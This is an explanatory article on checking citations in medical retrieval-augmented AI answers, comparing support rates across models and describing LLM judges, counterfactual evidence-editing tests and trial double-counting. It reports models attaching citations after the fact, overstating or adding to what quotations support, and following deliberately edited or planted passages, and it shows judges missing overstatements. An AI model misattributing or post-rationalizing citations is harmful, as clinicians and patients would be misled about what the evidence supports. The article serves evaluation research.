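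Some inference is unavoidable. The FDA's sentence gives a range of 30 to 45, and few people would object to the reader inferring that 38 lies within it. But a passage with advice about one drug would not by itself support the same advice about another drug in its class, because that inference needs medical knowledge the passage doesn't contain.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence often makes several claims. The sample answer's second sentence attributes a recommendation to a 2022 consensus, gives a lower limit for eGFR, and gives a dose. If the dose were wrong, a checker that treats the sentence as one claim would score it 0 out of 1, while a checker that splits it into three would score it 2 out of 3.

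*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for dividing answers more finely, because each claim in a long medical answer needs to be validated, traced and corrected separately. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) match individual claims with sentences in the sources and report that this makes checking more efficient for users. But small claims lose their context. For example, "The dose is 1,000 mg a day" cannot be checked until someone adds back the drug and the patient's kidney function.

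*Verifiable by Construction* keeps sentences whole. Its software removes the citations, splits the text into sentences, and uses a language model to select those that make a checkable clinical claim. This selection affects every percentage that follows. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 counted as claims, partly because it often put the substance of its answer inside the quotations.

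### Coverage and quotations

Citation coverage, the share of claims that have a citation, is the simplest measure, but the software needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a citation covers only the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so its coverage was 49.6%. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the figure would be 86.3%. The strict rule is better for readers, who can't tell which of five citations at the end of a paragraph belongs to which sentence. Neither rule takes account of what the source contains, so a model could reach full coverage by citing the same record for every claim.

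If the model has to quote its source, code can also run a verbatim check, which searches the cited record for the quotation. Most checks ignore small differences, such as capitalization or the type of dash. *Verifiable by Construction* also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle, if the pieces appear in the same order in the record.

The check catches invented and altered quotations, but not misleading ones. Suppose a record states that starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 is not recommended. A quotation that stops just before "is not recommended" appears in the record word for word, so it passes the check.

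### Entailment models and LLM judges

The software needs a model to compare meanings. An entailment model is a small language model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first establishes the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. It needs little computing power and gives the same result each time it runs on the same texts.

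An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions. It can give a reason for its verdict, point to the words it relied on, and take the question into account. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* receives only the question, the claim and the quotations. It may use the question to establish who the patient is, but not as evidence. Its verdict is full support, partial support, no support or contradiction, and when unsure between two, it must choose the one less favourable to the claim.

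Evaluators often combine the verdicts into two scores, citation recall and citation precision. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang introduced them in 2023 in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a study of search services that write cited answers. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, a system for adding citations to medical answers, use these versions:

Recall = claims that their citations, taken together, fully support / all claims

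Precision = citations that support their claim at least partly / all citations

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has four claims and four citations. Two claims have one citation each, which fully supports the claim. The third has two citations, which together support only part of it. The fourth has none. Every citation supports at least part of its claim, so precision is 4/4, or 100%. Only two claims are fully supported, so recall is 2/4, or 50%, and F₁ is 0.67. An evaluator who reported only precision would give the answer a perfect score, though half its claims lack full support.

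### Fourteen models and four guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction* applied these checks one after another to the same claims. The researchers, mostly at Johns Hopkins University, used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. The questions were about facts, patient cases or how to explain a choice to a patient.

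One model searched the guidelines once for each question, and the researchers gave all 14 models under test the same sections from that search, in effect an evidence pack. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with the section's identifier and a short exact quotation.

The table shows the results of each check for seven of the models. Each figure is a share of all the claims that model made.

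| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
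| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The lowest-ranked small models failed the early checks. GPT-4.1 mini gave no citation for half its claims, and nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the guideline.

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the verbatim check. Almost all of its claims had at least partial support, but only 37.1% had full support. A hospital that ran only the coverage and verbatim checks would have rated Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 as equal, although the share of fully supported claims was twice as high for GPT-5.4.

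### What the quotations left out

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day, from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition with high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks, so a nurse could not use it to confirm when to start the drug.

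The researchers call this an unsupported addition and distinguish it from three kinds of overstatement. The shares below are of the 3,145 claims, across all 14 models, that had an exact quotation but were not fully supported. The aspirin example is real, and the others are invented.

| Shortfall | What the claim does | Aspirin example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quotation does not mention | Adds "from 12 weeks' gestation" | 87% |
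| Strength inflation | Makes the advice firmer or more certain | "May consider aspirin" becomes "must take aspirin" | 9% |
| Scope inflation | Extends the advice to more people | "Women at high risk" becomes "all pregnant women" | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | "Women who took aspirin had less pre-eclampsia" becomes "aspirin prevented pre-eclampsia" | Under 1% |

Outright contradictions were very rare. The judge found two among more than 7,000 claims.

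An addition may come from another part of the guideline or from the model's memory. To find out which, the researchers ran a recovery test. They gave a language model each claim that had an unsupported addition, along with every section the answering model had read, and had it search for text that established the whole claim. Code then confirmed that this text was in the guideline.

The test found such text for 316 of the 345 Claude Opus 5 claims it examined. Counting these claims as supported raises Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's score rises from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 38 points to 8. The higher figures are less certain than the original ones because the same model found the text and judged it sufficient, apparently without human review.

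If they are roughly right, most of Claude Opus 5's additions were in the evidence pack and the model quoted too little of it, which is a much smaller fault than inventing them. Software could run the same search after each answer and attach the missing quotations. Without that, a doctor who sees only the quotations cannot tell which additions come from the guideline.

### How much depended on the instructions

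The original instructions asked for a "SHORT" quotation. The researchers tried again with one change, asking for a quotation that supports every point of the claim. Full support rose to 54.0% of claims for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1 mini because it cited fewer of its claims. Quotations across all the models became 27% longer.

Part of Claude Opus 5's gain may be luck. Three runs with the original instructions gave 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, an average of 41.2%, and the published comparison uses the lowest. Measured from the average, the new instructions added about 13 points instead of 17. (GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4% over its three runs.)

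Long sentences explain some of the difference between models, because a longer sentence makes more points that the cited passage must support. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, and the judge found full support for 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, with full support for 72.1% of its longest claims and 81.0% of its shortest.

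These conditions are favourable because every question came from the guidelines and the search usually found the right section. A hospital should therefore expect lower scores on questions that its documents answer only in part.

### Can we trust the judge?

All the support figures come from an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave each verdict by majority over three attempts. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with one on 91.4% of cases and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other (91.4%).

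Whenever the judge and a researcher disagreed, the judge was stricter. Both researchers upheld all 30 of its verdicts of full support. This strictness is safer for a doctor because it makes the tool more likely to reject a good citation than to accept a bad one. But 30 is a small sample. Even if 9% of these verdicts were wrong overall, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in 17.

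Changing the judge changed the scores. The table shows the share of claims with an exact quotation that each judge considered fully supported.

| Model that wrote the answer | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |

All three judges rank these models in the same order, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score varies by 20 points between judges. A hospital that requires a system to support at least 70% of its claims would accept Gemini 3.8 Flash under one judge and reject it under another. Readers therefore need to know which judge was used, and with what instructions, to interpret a published support rate.

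DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the claims and ran the recovery test, and was also one of the 14 models tested. The researchers found no sign that it favoured its own answers, though they could not rule out an influence from the earlier stages.

### Judges and overstatement

In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on claims that are slightly too strong for their source. Their benchmark, ForceBench, pairs each passage with a claim it supports and a claim that goes a little further. In one case, the passage gives the number of people an Ebola patient typically infects as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as 2.0. In another, the passage reports a trial in children, and the stronger claim applies the evidence to patients in general.

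The stronger claim can go too far in five ways. It may turn an association into a cause, a possibility into a certainty, a subgroup into everyone, an old finding into a current one, or a range into an exact figure. Two research assistants reviewed 433 candidate pairs, and the main test uses 198 of those that passed. The assistants judged only whether the passage justified the stronger claim, not whether it was true.

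A judge fails on a pair unless it scores the supported claim higher than the stronger one:

Failure rate = pairs in which score(stronger) ≥ score(supported) / all pairs

Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on 47.2% of pairs with an ordinary instruction to assess support. They failed on 24.5% when instructed to consider how strong the evidence was. Naming the five ways of overstating made no further difference. A simple program that counted shared words failed on 32.8%, fewer than the judges with the ordinary instruction.

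These figures understate how well the judges would perform in use. A tie counts as a failure, and a judge limited to full, partial or no support will often give both claims the same label. If it labels both partly supported, it has underrated the good claim but has not accepted the overstatement. The word-counting program seldom ties because its scores are fine-grained. Wang and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult passages, so the failure rate does not estimate how often judges err on ordinary answers.

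ForceBench covers overstatements but leaves out the more common plain additions, like the 12 weeks in the aspirin example, which made up 87% of the shortfalls in *Verifiable by Construction*. But that 87% also came from an LLM judge. If the judge tends to miss overstatements, it called some overstated claims fully supported, and overstatement is more common than the table suggests.

### Why published support rates differ

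Other medical studies give support rates from about a quarter to about four fifths, largely because they measure different things.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented SourceCheckup, which compares the statements in a model's answer with the web sources the model cites. The study's 1,200 medical questions produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with doctors 88% of the time. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that for the models it tested, half or more of the responses lacked full support.

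This result is for whole responses, and a response fails if any of its statements lacks support. About half of responses can therefore fail even when a model supports 90% of its statements. If each response has seven statements, and each is supported independently of the others, all seven will have support in 0.9⁷, or 48%, of responses.

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, gave four models abstracts from PubMed and asked them 500 biomedical questions. An entailment model then compared each sentence with each source it cited. With three or five abstracts per question, it found support for only 27% to 41% of these pairs, and the rate fell further with more abstracts. (*VeriCite (2025)*, a method for producing more reliable citations, is a different piece of work.)

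Testing each pair of sentence and cited abstract separately is strict. If a sentence combines one finding from each of two abstracts and cites both, neither abstract supports the whole sentence, so both pairs can fail. *MedCite* joins the cited documents before judging recall, so the same sentence would pass.

Ma and colleagues also gave the models the abstracts known to be relevant to each question. The answers improved, but the support rate barely rose. They conclude that much of the problem lies in how models cite rather than in what the search finds, which fits the recovery test. The entailment model may also be keeping the support rate low, because better abstracts would not raise it if the model often rejects paraphrases.

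Wang and colleagues report the highest rates. In one *MedCite* experiment, GPT-4o answered medical questions without any sources, and a search then attached PubMed papers to each statement. Citation recall was 79.72% and precision 80.95%. With Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 60.89% and 53.90%. The papers were added after the answers were written, so even high citation recall is no evidence that an answer relied on its sources.

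| Study | What the checker compares | When the citation passes |
|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | A statement and the web source cited for it | The source supports the statement; a response needs this for every statement |
| MedCite | A statement and its cited documents | Full support from all of them together for recall; partial support from one for precision |
| VERICITE | A sentence and one cited abstract | The entailment model finds that the abstract establishes the sentence |
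| Verifiable by Construction | A sentence and the exact quotations given for it | The quotations support every point |
| ForceBench | One passage with two claims of different strength | Not applicable, since it tests the judge, which must prefer the supported claim |

A whole paper is more likely than a short quotation to contain every detail of a claim, but the reader has to find those details. The score for quotations is more useful to a doctor with two minutes, because it measures what she can confirm without opening the paper.

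### Building the answer from extracted sentences

Software can build an answer out of quotations instead of checking them afterwards. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, did this for a competition in which systems answered questions about a patient's hospital notes in at most 75 words. One model selected the relevant sentences from the notes. A language model then drafted a template for the question, and the software copied the selected sentences into it, each with its number.

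Nothing can be misquoted this way, but the language model still writes the template. In a published example, the template opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", followed by three sentences from the notes. One gives the reason for the operation, a ruptured aneurysm in the body's main artery. Another describes the operation itself, and the last reports that the wound is healing well. Neither of these is a reason for the surgery, so the template turns two genuine quotations into false explanations. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors and recommend checking them too.

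The method also depends on choosing the right sentences, because exact copying does not prevent omissions. Human annotators had marked 48.1% of the sentences the system cited as essential, and the system cited 56.8% of all the essential sentences. For the organisers' comparison system, a larger language model, 71.6% of the cited sentences were essential, but it cited only 21.9% of all the essential ones.

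Copied sentences are also long and repetitive. Many of the answers exceeded 75 words, so a language model shortened them, which meant the exact wording was no longer guaranteed. Copying alone also cannot apply a general rule to a particular patient. The software could copy the recommendation for an eGFR between 30 and 44, but the template or the doctor would have to add "this includes your patient, whose eGFR is 38". Template filling therefore suits factual questions about a chart or a guideline better than questions about what to do next.

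### How many unsupported claims get through?

A good checker still lets some unsupported claims pass. Suppose, in an invented example, that models write 1,000 claims, of which 100 lack full support. A checker that catches 90% of these and passes 95% of the other 900 would miss 10 claims that lack full support and wrongly flag 45 supported ones.

| | Claims | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 100 | 10 | 90 |
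| Supported | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 865 | 135 |

Of the 865 claims that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) are not fully supported by their sources. If errors are independent, an answer made up of ten passed claims has about an 11% chance of containing at least one such claim (1 − (1 − 10/865)¹⁰). Without the checker, the chance would be 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The checker is worth having, but a third of the claims it rejects would be good ones, and the answer loses them unless someone reviews them.

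The result depends heavily on which model writes the answers. If 60% of its claims lacked full support, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 5's quotations, the same checker would pass 60 unsupported claims and 380 supported ones. Nearly 14% of the passed claims would be unsupported, and about 77% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

Errors are probably not independent, because a document missing from the evidence pack may leave several claims in the same answer unsupported. Such clustering puts the same number of unsupported claims into fewer answers, with more in each. In the extreme case, all ten unsupported claims in the first example would fall in a single answer, and only about 1.2% of answers would be affected.

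The checker's mistakes may also cluster. An average catch rate of 90% could be 98% for additions and 50% for ranges restated as exact figures. Answers about doses contain many ranges, so they would be less safe than the average suggests. For the same reason, a second check may add little. A second judge that caught 90% of what the first one missed would leave only one unsupported claim in the original 1,000. But if both judges overlook the same kind of overstatement, all ten would remain, and a majority vote over three attempts by one model would not remove them either.

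## Did the answer depend on the evidence it cites?

Suppose two models both write "The FDA advises against starting metformin at this eGFR (A)", one from record A and the other from memory. A support check gives both answers the same result, and a pharmacist with access to the records couldn't tell which model had used record A.

The two answers differ in reliance, because only the first would have changed if record A had been different. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) include reliance in their definition of a faithful citation. The model must have received the cited document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model already has its answer and then finds a document to cite for it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the causal link as a critical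 assumption that remains unverified.

### Changing the evidence

To test reliance, an evaluator has to change the evidence and run the model again. The simplest change is to remove the cited passage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a work on designing trustworthy AI systems, gives a formula for the effect:

CAS(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

The counterfactual attribution score (CAS) is the share of runs in which claim c appears with document d in the evidence pack, minus the share in which it appears without d. In an invented example, a model gives the FDA's advice in 95 of 100 runs with record A in the pack and in 90 of 100 without it. The score is 0.05, so the record hardly affected the answer. For a hospital's own rule, which was not in the model's training data, the claim might appear in 95 of 100 runs with the record and 2 of 100 without it, for a score of 0.93.

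A low score is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the record, or it may have read the record but been able to answer from memory without it. Another record may also contain the same fact, so the answer changes only when both are removed. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) found a related effect on questions that need facts from two passages. Removing both passages harmed the answers far more than removing either one. An evaluator who removes passages only one at a time can therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on the pack.

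Replacing the passage with one that gives the opposite advice is a stronger test. If the answer follows the new passage, it almost certainly depended on that passage, because the model would not have produced the false advice from its training alone. Moving the passage tests whether the same evidence has the same effect wherever it appears.

| Change | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
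|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited passage | The model needed the passage, or the shorter pack disturbed the answer in some other way | The model ignored the passage, another passage has the same fact, or memory filled the gap |
| Replace it with the opposite advice | The model used the new passage | Memory or another passage outweighed it, or the model took it for an error |
| Move it | The answer depends on the layout of the pack as well as its content | The placement made no difference, but the model may or may not have used the passage |

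Answers can also vary between runs on the same pack, so the evaluator needs several runs with nothing changed for comparison.

### RAG-Stress

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a large test around replaced evidence and ran it on fifteen systems. They first asked each question without any documents (closed-book) and noted which ones the model got right. They then edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to that wrong answer.

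Each model was tested under a strict instruction to use the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, and under a soft instruction to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

The medical part of the test used 1,000 questions from the US licensing exam and 1,000 from the Chinese one. The edited passage always supported one of the wrong options. The table gives the average misleading rate for each group of systems.

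| Systems | English, strict | English, soft | Chinese, strict | Chinese, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large models run as online services, such as GPT-5.6 | 24.0% | 11.1% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Four small open models | 40.3% | 23.4% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Four models trained to search | 49.9% | 40.1% | 51.1% | 41.8% |

Zhou and colleagues count each switch as a failure because the model gave up a correct answer. The best models seldom switched, which is the more striking result for anyone interested in reliance. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 adopted the edited answer on only 21.4% of the English questions. For most of the others, it evidently did not take its answer from the edited passage.

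Some of this resistance has explanations other than a failure to use the evidence. The researchers left the other passages unchanged, some of which may have supported the original answer. Human reviewers also found faults in 12% of a sample of the English medical edits. The models gave short answers without citations, so the test does not show which passages they would have cited.

The medical figures are averages over three versions of each passage, with the key statement near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. For general-knowledge questions, Zhou and colleagues report results for each position separately. On one set of these questions, the average misleading rate under the strict instruction was 37.0% with the statement at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A check on two models with 300 questions confirmed that the statement had more effect at the end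 than in the middle, by about ten percentage points. The difference between the beginning and the middle could have been due to chance.

The order of whole passages may matter too. In a separate experiment under the strict instruction, moving the edited passage from first to last place raised the misleading rate by 11.6 points for Qwen3-8B. The rate rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3-8B, which could be due to chance. An auditor who wants to reproduce an answer therefore needs the order of the passages as well as their text.

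### Citations that follow a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations of Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. After the model had answered a question from five passages, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. Without context, the phrase doesn't support the answer, so the model should still have cited the original passage.

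They counted the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase 12% of the time when they had added it to a random passage, and 57% of the time when they had added it to a relevant passage that the first answer had not cited.

Other researchers have repeated the second figure without its context. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, reports that current systems attach up to 57% of their citations after the fact. The experiment covered one model, and the 57% applies only after someone has planted a phrase to attract the citation. The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations models post-rationalize.

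Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still there.

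Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Because the model was already citing these passages, the citation rate without planted words was 100%. With planted words, the new answer cited the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted citations.

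A moved citation is hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted passage does contain the claim's words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the cases by hand. The experiment also tests how the model attaches a citation, which is separate from where it got the answer. A model could take the answer from the article on Ledger and then choose a citation by matching words. Its answer would rely on the evidence, but on a different passage from the one it cites.

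### Training models to use what they retrieve

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this training, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the score depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. None of the three was measurably better than the original at keeping its citations in place, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The result isn't surprising, since nothing in the scoring penalised a wrong citation.

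*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards the use of evidence directly. Its models search a medical collection, reason in writing, and refer to each retrieved document by a label. A language model judges each step against 15 yes-or-no criteria that clinicians helped to design. The criteria cover whether the model formulates a clear clinical question, finds relevant evidence, weighs it, applies it to the patient, and reviews its decision.

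In one example, a child has leprosy with four numb patches of skin. The trained model cites one document for the rule that the more extensive form of the disease starts at six patches, and another for treating the milder form with two drugs, so it rejects the options that add a third drug. An untrained model ignores the number of patches and picks the three-drug treatment for adults.

FaithMed training improved accuracy across seven sets of medical questions. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% with search but no extra training, 56.5% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 61.2% after FaithMed training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6%, 41.0% and 47.8% under the same three conditions. The larger model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, which is still low.

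These scores are only indirect evidence that the model relied on the documents. The judge reads the model's written reasoning, and a model can plausibly describe using a document it didn't depend on. The judge also scores the models on the same criteria it rewarded in training. Zhang and colleagues did not alter the evidence to see whether the answers changed with it. In the leprosy case, an evaluator could change the threshold from six patches to three. A model that relies on the document should then choose the three-drug treatment for a child with four patches.

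### Does it matter where a supported claim came from?

Some would argue that a supported claim is good enough, however the model produced it. A doctor who has known the metformin limit for years may look up the FDA notice only when she needs a reference, and nobody would object to her citation. On this view, a hospital should spend its money on better support checks rather than on experiments to find out how its model reaches an answer.

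A model answering from memory may cite the revised KDIGO guideline while repeating the old advice. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), by the developers of a medical language model, reports that memory alone is not enough for details such as dosing changes between editions of a guideline, and that retrieval reduced recommendations of obsolete treatments. A model that ignores what it retrieves would lose this benefit.

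Defenders of support checks can reasonably reply that if the new guideline sets a different limit, the cited passage contradicts the claim and the check should catch it. There would then be no need to test separately whether the answer relied on the passage.

But memory can also determine which record the model cites. Suppose the FDA tightened its rule in record A to forbid metformin at any eGFR below 45, while record B still recommended 1,000 mg a day for the doctor's patient. A model that had learned that recommendation in training could repeat it and cite only B, regardless of the change to A. The citation would pass a support check because B supports the claim. The check examines only cited records, so it cannot detect that the answer didn't take A into account.

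RAG-Stress gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the passage is wrong or a committee has changed its advice. Under the soft instruction, GPT-5.6 followed the edited passage on 9.8% of the English medical questions. If it treated real revisions the same way, it would usually keep the old advice. It would probably do better in practice, because a real revision comes with a date and an explanation, and the edits contradicted facts that were still true.

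Before replacing a guideline, a hospital can test whether answers depend on it by running the same questions with the old and new versions and counting how many of the answers that should change actually change.

### When the pack is wrong

A model that follows its pack strictly will also repeat the pack's mistakes. If a copying error in record B changed the lower limit for metformin from an eGFR of 30 to 13, the model would recommend the drug to patients for whom the FDA rules it out. The answer would still pass all three checks, because the citation would be in the pack, the passage would support the claim, and the answer would change if the passage did.

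*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested nine leading models on medical evidence in which the researchers had replaced the real treatments with implausible or dangerous ones, in one case a toaster. The models reasoned from this evidence with high confidence. An analysis of a model's internals in the toaster case suggested that its own knowledge became active briefly when the toaster first appeared, and that the rest of the evidence then overrode it.

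This seems to conflict with RAG-Stress, where the largest models usually resisted, but the tasks were different. In RAG-Stress the models had already shown that they knew the right answer, whereas a question about what a set of trials found is hard to answer without the trials. Models may therefore be most likely to follow the evidence they are given when they know least about the subject and so are least able to notice a mistake.

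Even without tampering, a pack can contain errors because its sources are out of date. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) points out that few studies of medical RAG examine outdated or contradictory evidence. The leprosy example may involve an outdated source. Since 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended the same three drugs for both forms of the disease, so the trained model applied its documents correctly but arrived at a treatment that the WHO has replaced.

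Telling a model to trust its documents more may not help. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave two small models 500 general-knowledge questions. The strict instruction raised the rate at which false passages overturned correct answers by 14.0 percentage points for one model and 9.7 for the other. It brought no measurable benefit on questions the models had got wrong from memory, where accurate passages corrected between 70% and 73% of the answers under either instruction.

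Both instructions required a single short answer, which left the models no way to report a disagreement. A medical system could answer from the pack and add a warning when the model would have answered differently without it. The software can find these cases by also asking each question without the pack, and can send them to a pharmacist. This would raise false alarms whenever a guideline had really changed, but a pharmacist should probably see those answers too.

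## Does the evidence as a whole justify the claim?

Every check so far examines one citation at a time. An answer can pass them all and still reach the wrong conclusion, because whether the evidence supports a conclusion also depends on how many separate studies there are, how good they are, which patients they cover, and what the pack leaves out. For example, "yes, start metformin" with a valid citation to record B would ignore the FDA's advice in record A.

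### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces several papers. The main report comes first, and analyses of subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up may appear for years afterwards. These papers can add detail, but they count as one study because they describe the same trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link them.

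Counting a trial twice makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In an invented example, a trial finds a benefit with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large 6% of the time. If software mistakes a second paper reporting the same result from that trial for a new trial and pools the two, the p-value falls to 0.008, even though the second paper adds no patients.

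In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. They built 14 test cases, which they call families, each with a fixed medical claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions to that evidence. They used publication records and trial registrations to establish which papers came from the same trial.

In one family, the claim is that erenumab, a drug for preventing migraines, reduces their frequency in adults with episodic migraine. The initial evidence is the 2017 main report of the STRIVE trial. The two possible additions are a 2021 paper that reanalyses the STRIVE data and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

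Krishna and colleagues tested recognition and aggregation in separate calls, so the model could not see its earlier answers. In the recognition test, GPT-5.5 received both added papers and had to pick the one with independent evidence. It picked ARISE in all ten calls, five with each order of the papers. In the aggregation test, it received the main STRIVE report and the later STRIVE paper, and judged how well they supported the claim together. It marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five calls.

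GPT-5.5 got the same scores in the two other original families of this kind, on dupilumab for asthma and on a class of drugs for kidney disease. When the addition was an exact copy of evidence it already had, it treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged in all 45 calls.

The two tasks had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and ruled out later reports from the same trial, but the aggregation prompt did not. GPT-5.5 may have counted separate publications as independent. In a follow-up on the kidney family, the researchers added the general rule to the aggregation prompt, and the error disappeared in all five calls.

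They also tried a remedy on two later families, one on early HIV treatment and one on immunotherapy for lung cancer. They labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to group the papers by trial before judging them. The table shows in how many of five calls the model wrongly counted the second paper as independent.

| Model | HIV, ungrouped | HIV, grouped | Lung cancer, ungrouped | Lung cancer, grouped |
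|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 5 | No valid replies |
| Ministral-3-8B | No valid replies | No valid replies | 5 | 0 |

Replies were invalid if they broke the required format or misquoted the evidence. With grouping, GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial in every call, so the instruction had not simply made it less likely to credit evidence in general.

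In the three original families, Qwen3-4B recognised the independent trial every time, but it miscounted the second paper in both families where its aggregation replies were valid. Ministral-3-8B did the same for erenumab. Gemma and Llama picked the right paper in only half the recognition calls, the score they would get by always choosing the first option.

Krishna and colleagues selected families that isolate one kind of error, so the results don't show how often models miscount trials in ordinary use. Repeating a call five times shows whether a model is consistent on that case but adds no new cases. Grouping helped only two of the five models, and the evidence for it comes from only two families.

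Software could do the grouping by storing a trial registration number with each record and counting the trials. For papers that give no number, Krishna and colleagues point to Aggregator, an existing program that uses PubMed data to predict which articles report the same trial. Guidelines can overlap too. In the metformin pack, record B summarises a consensus that KDIGO helped to write and record C is KDIGO's own guideline, so their agreement is not that of two independent authorities.

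### Weak studies

Separate trials may still deserve different weight. The software can use ranking weights to favour strong studies when it builds the pack, but the conclusion also has to reflect each study's quality. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that audits each paper before counting it. A language model applies up to 11 checks based on standard reporting guidelines for medical research. These include whether the numbers of participants are consistent, whether the paper explains how the researchers handled missing data, and whether they justified the sample size.

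The system then combines the results in five steps:

1. Each check scores 1 for a pass, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for a fail. The paper's quality, q, is the average over the checks that apply to its type of study.
2. The system multiplies q by 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how closely the paper's passages resemble text it has already counted.
3. It adds up these products separately for papers that support the claim (S), refute it (R) or do neither (N).
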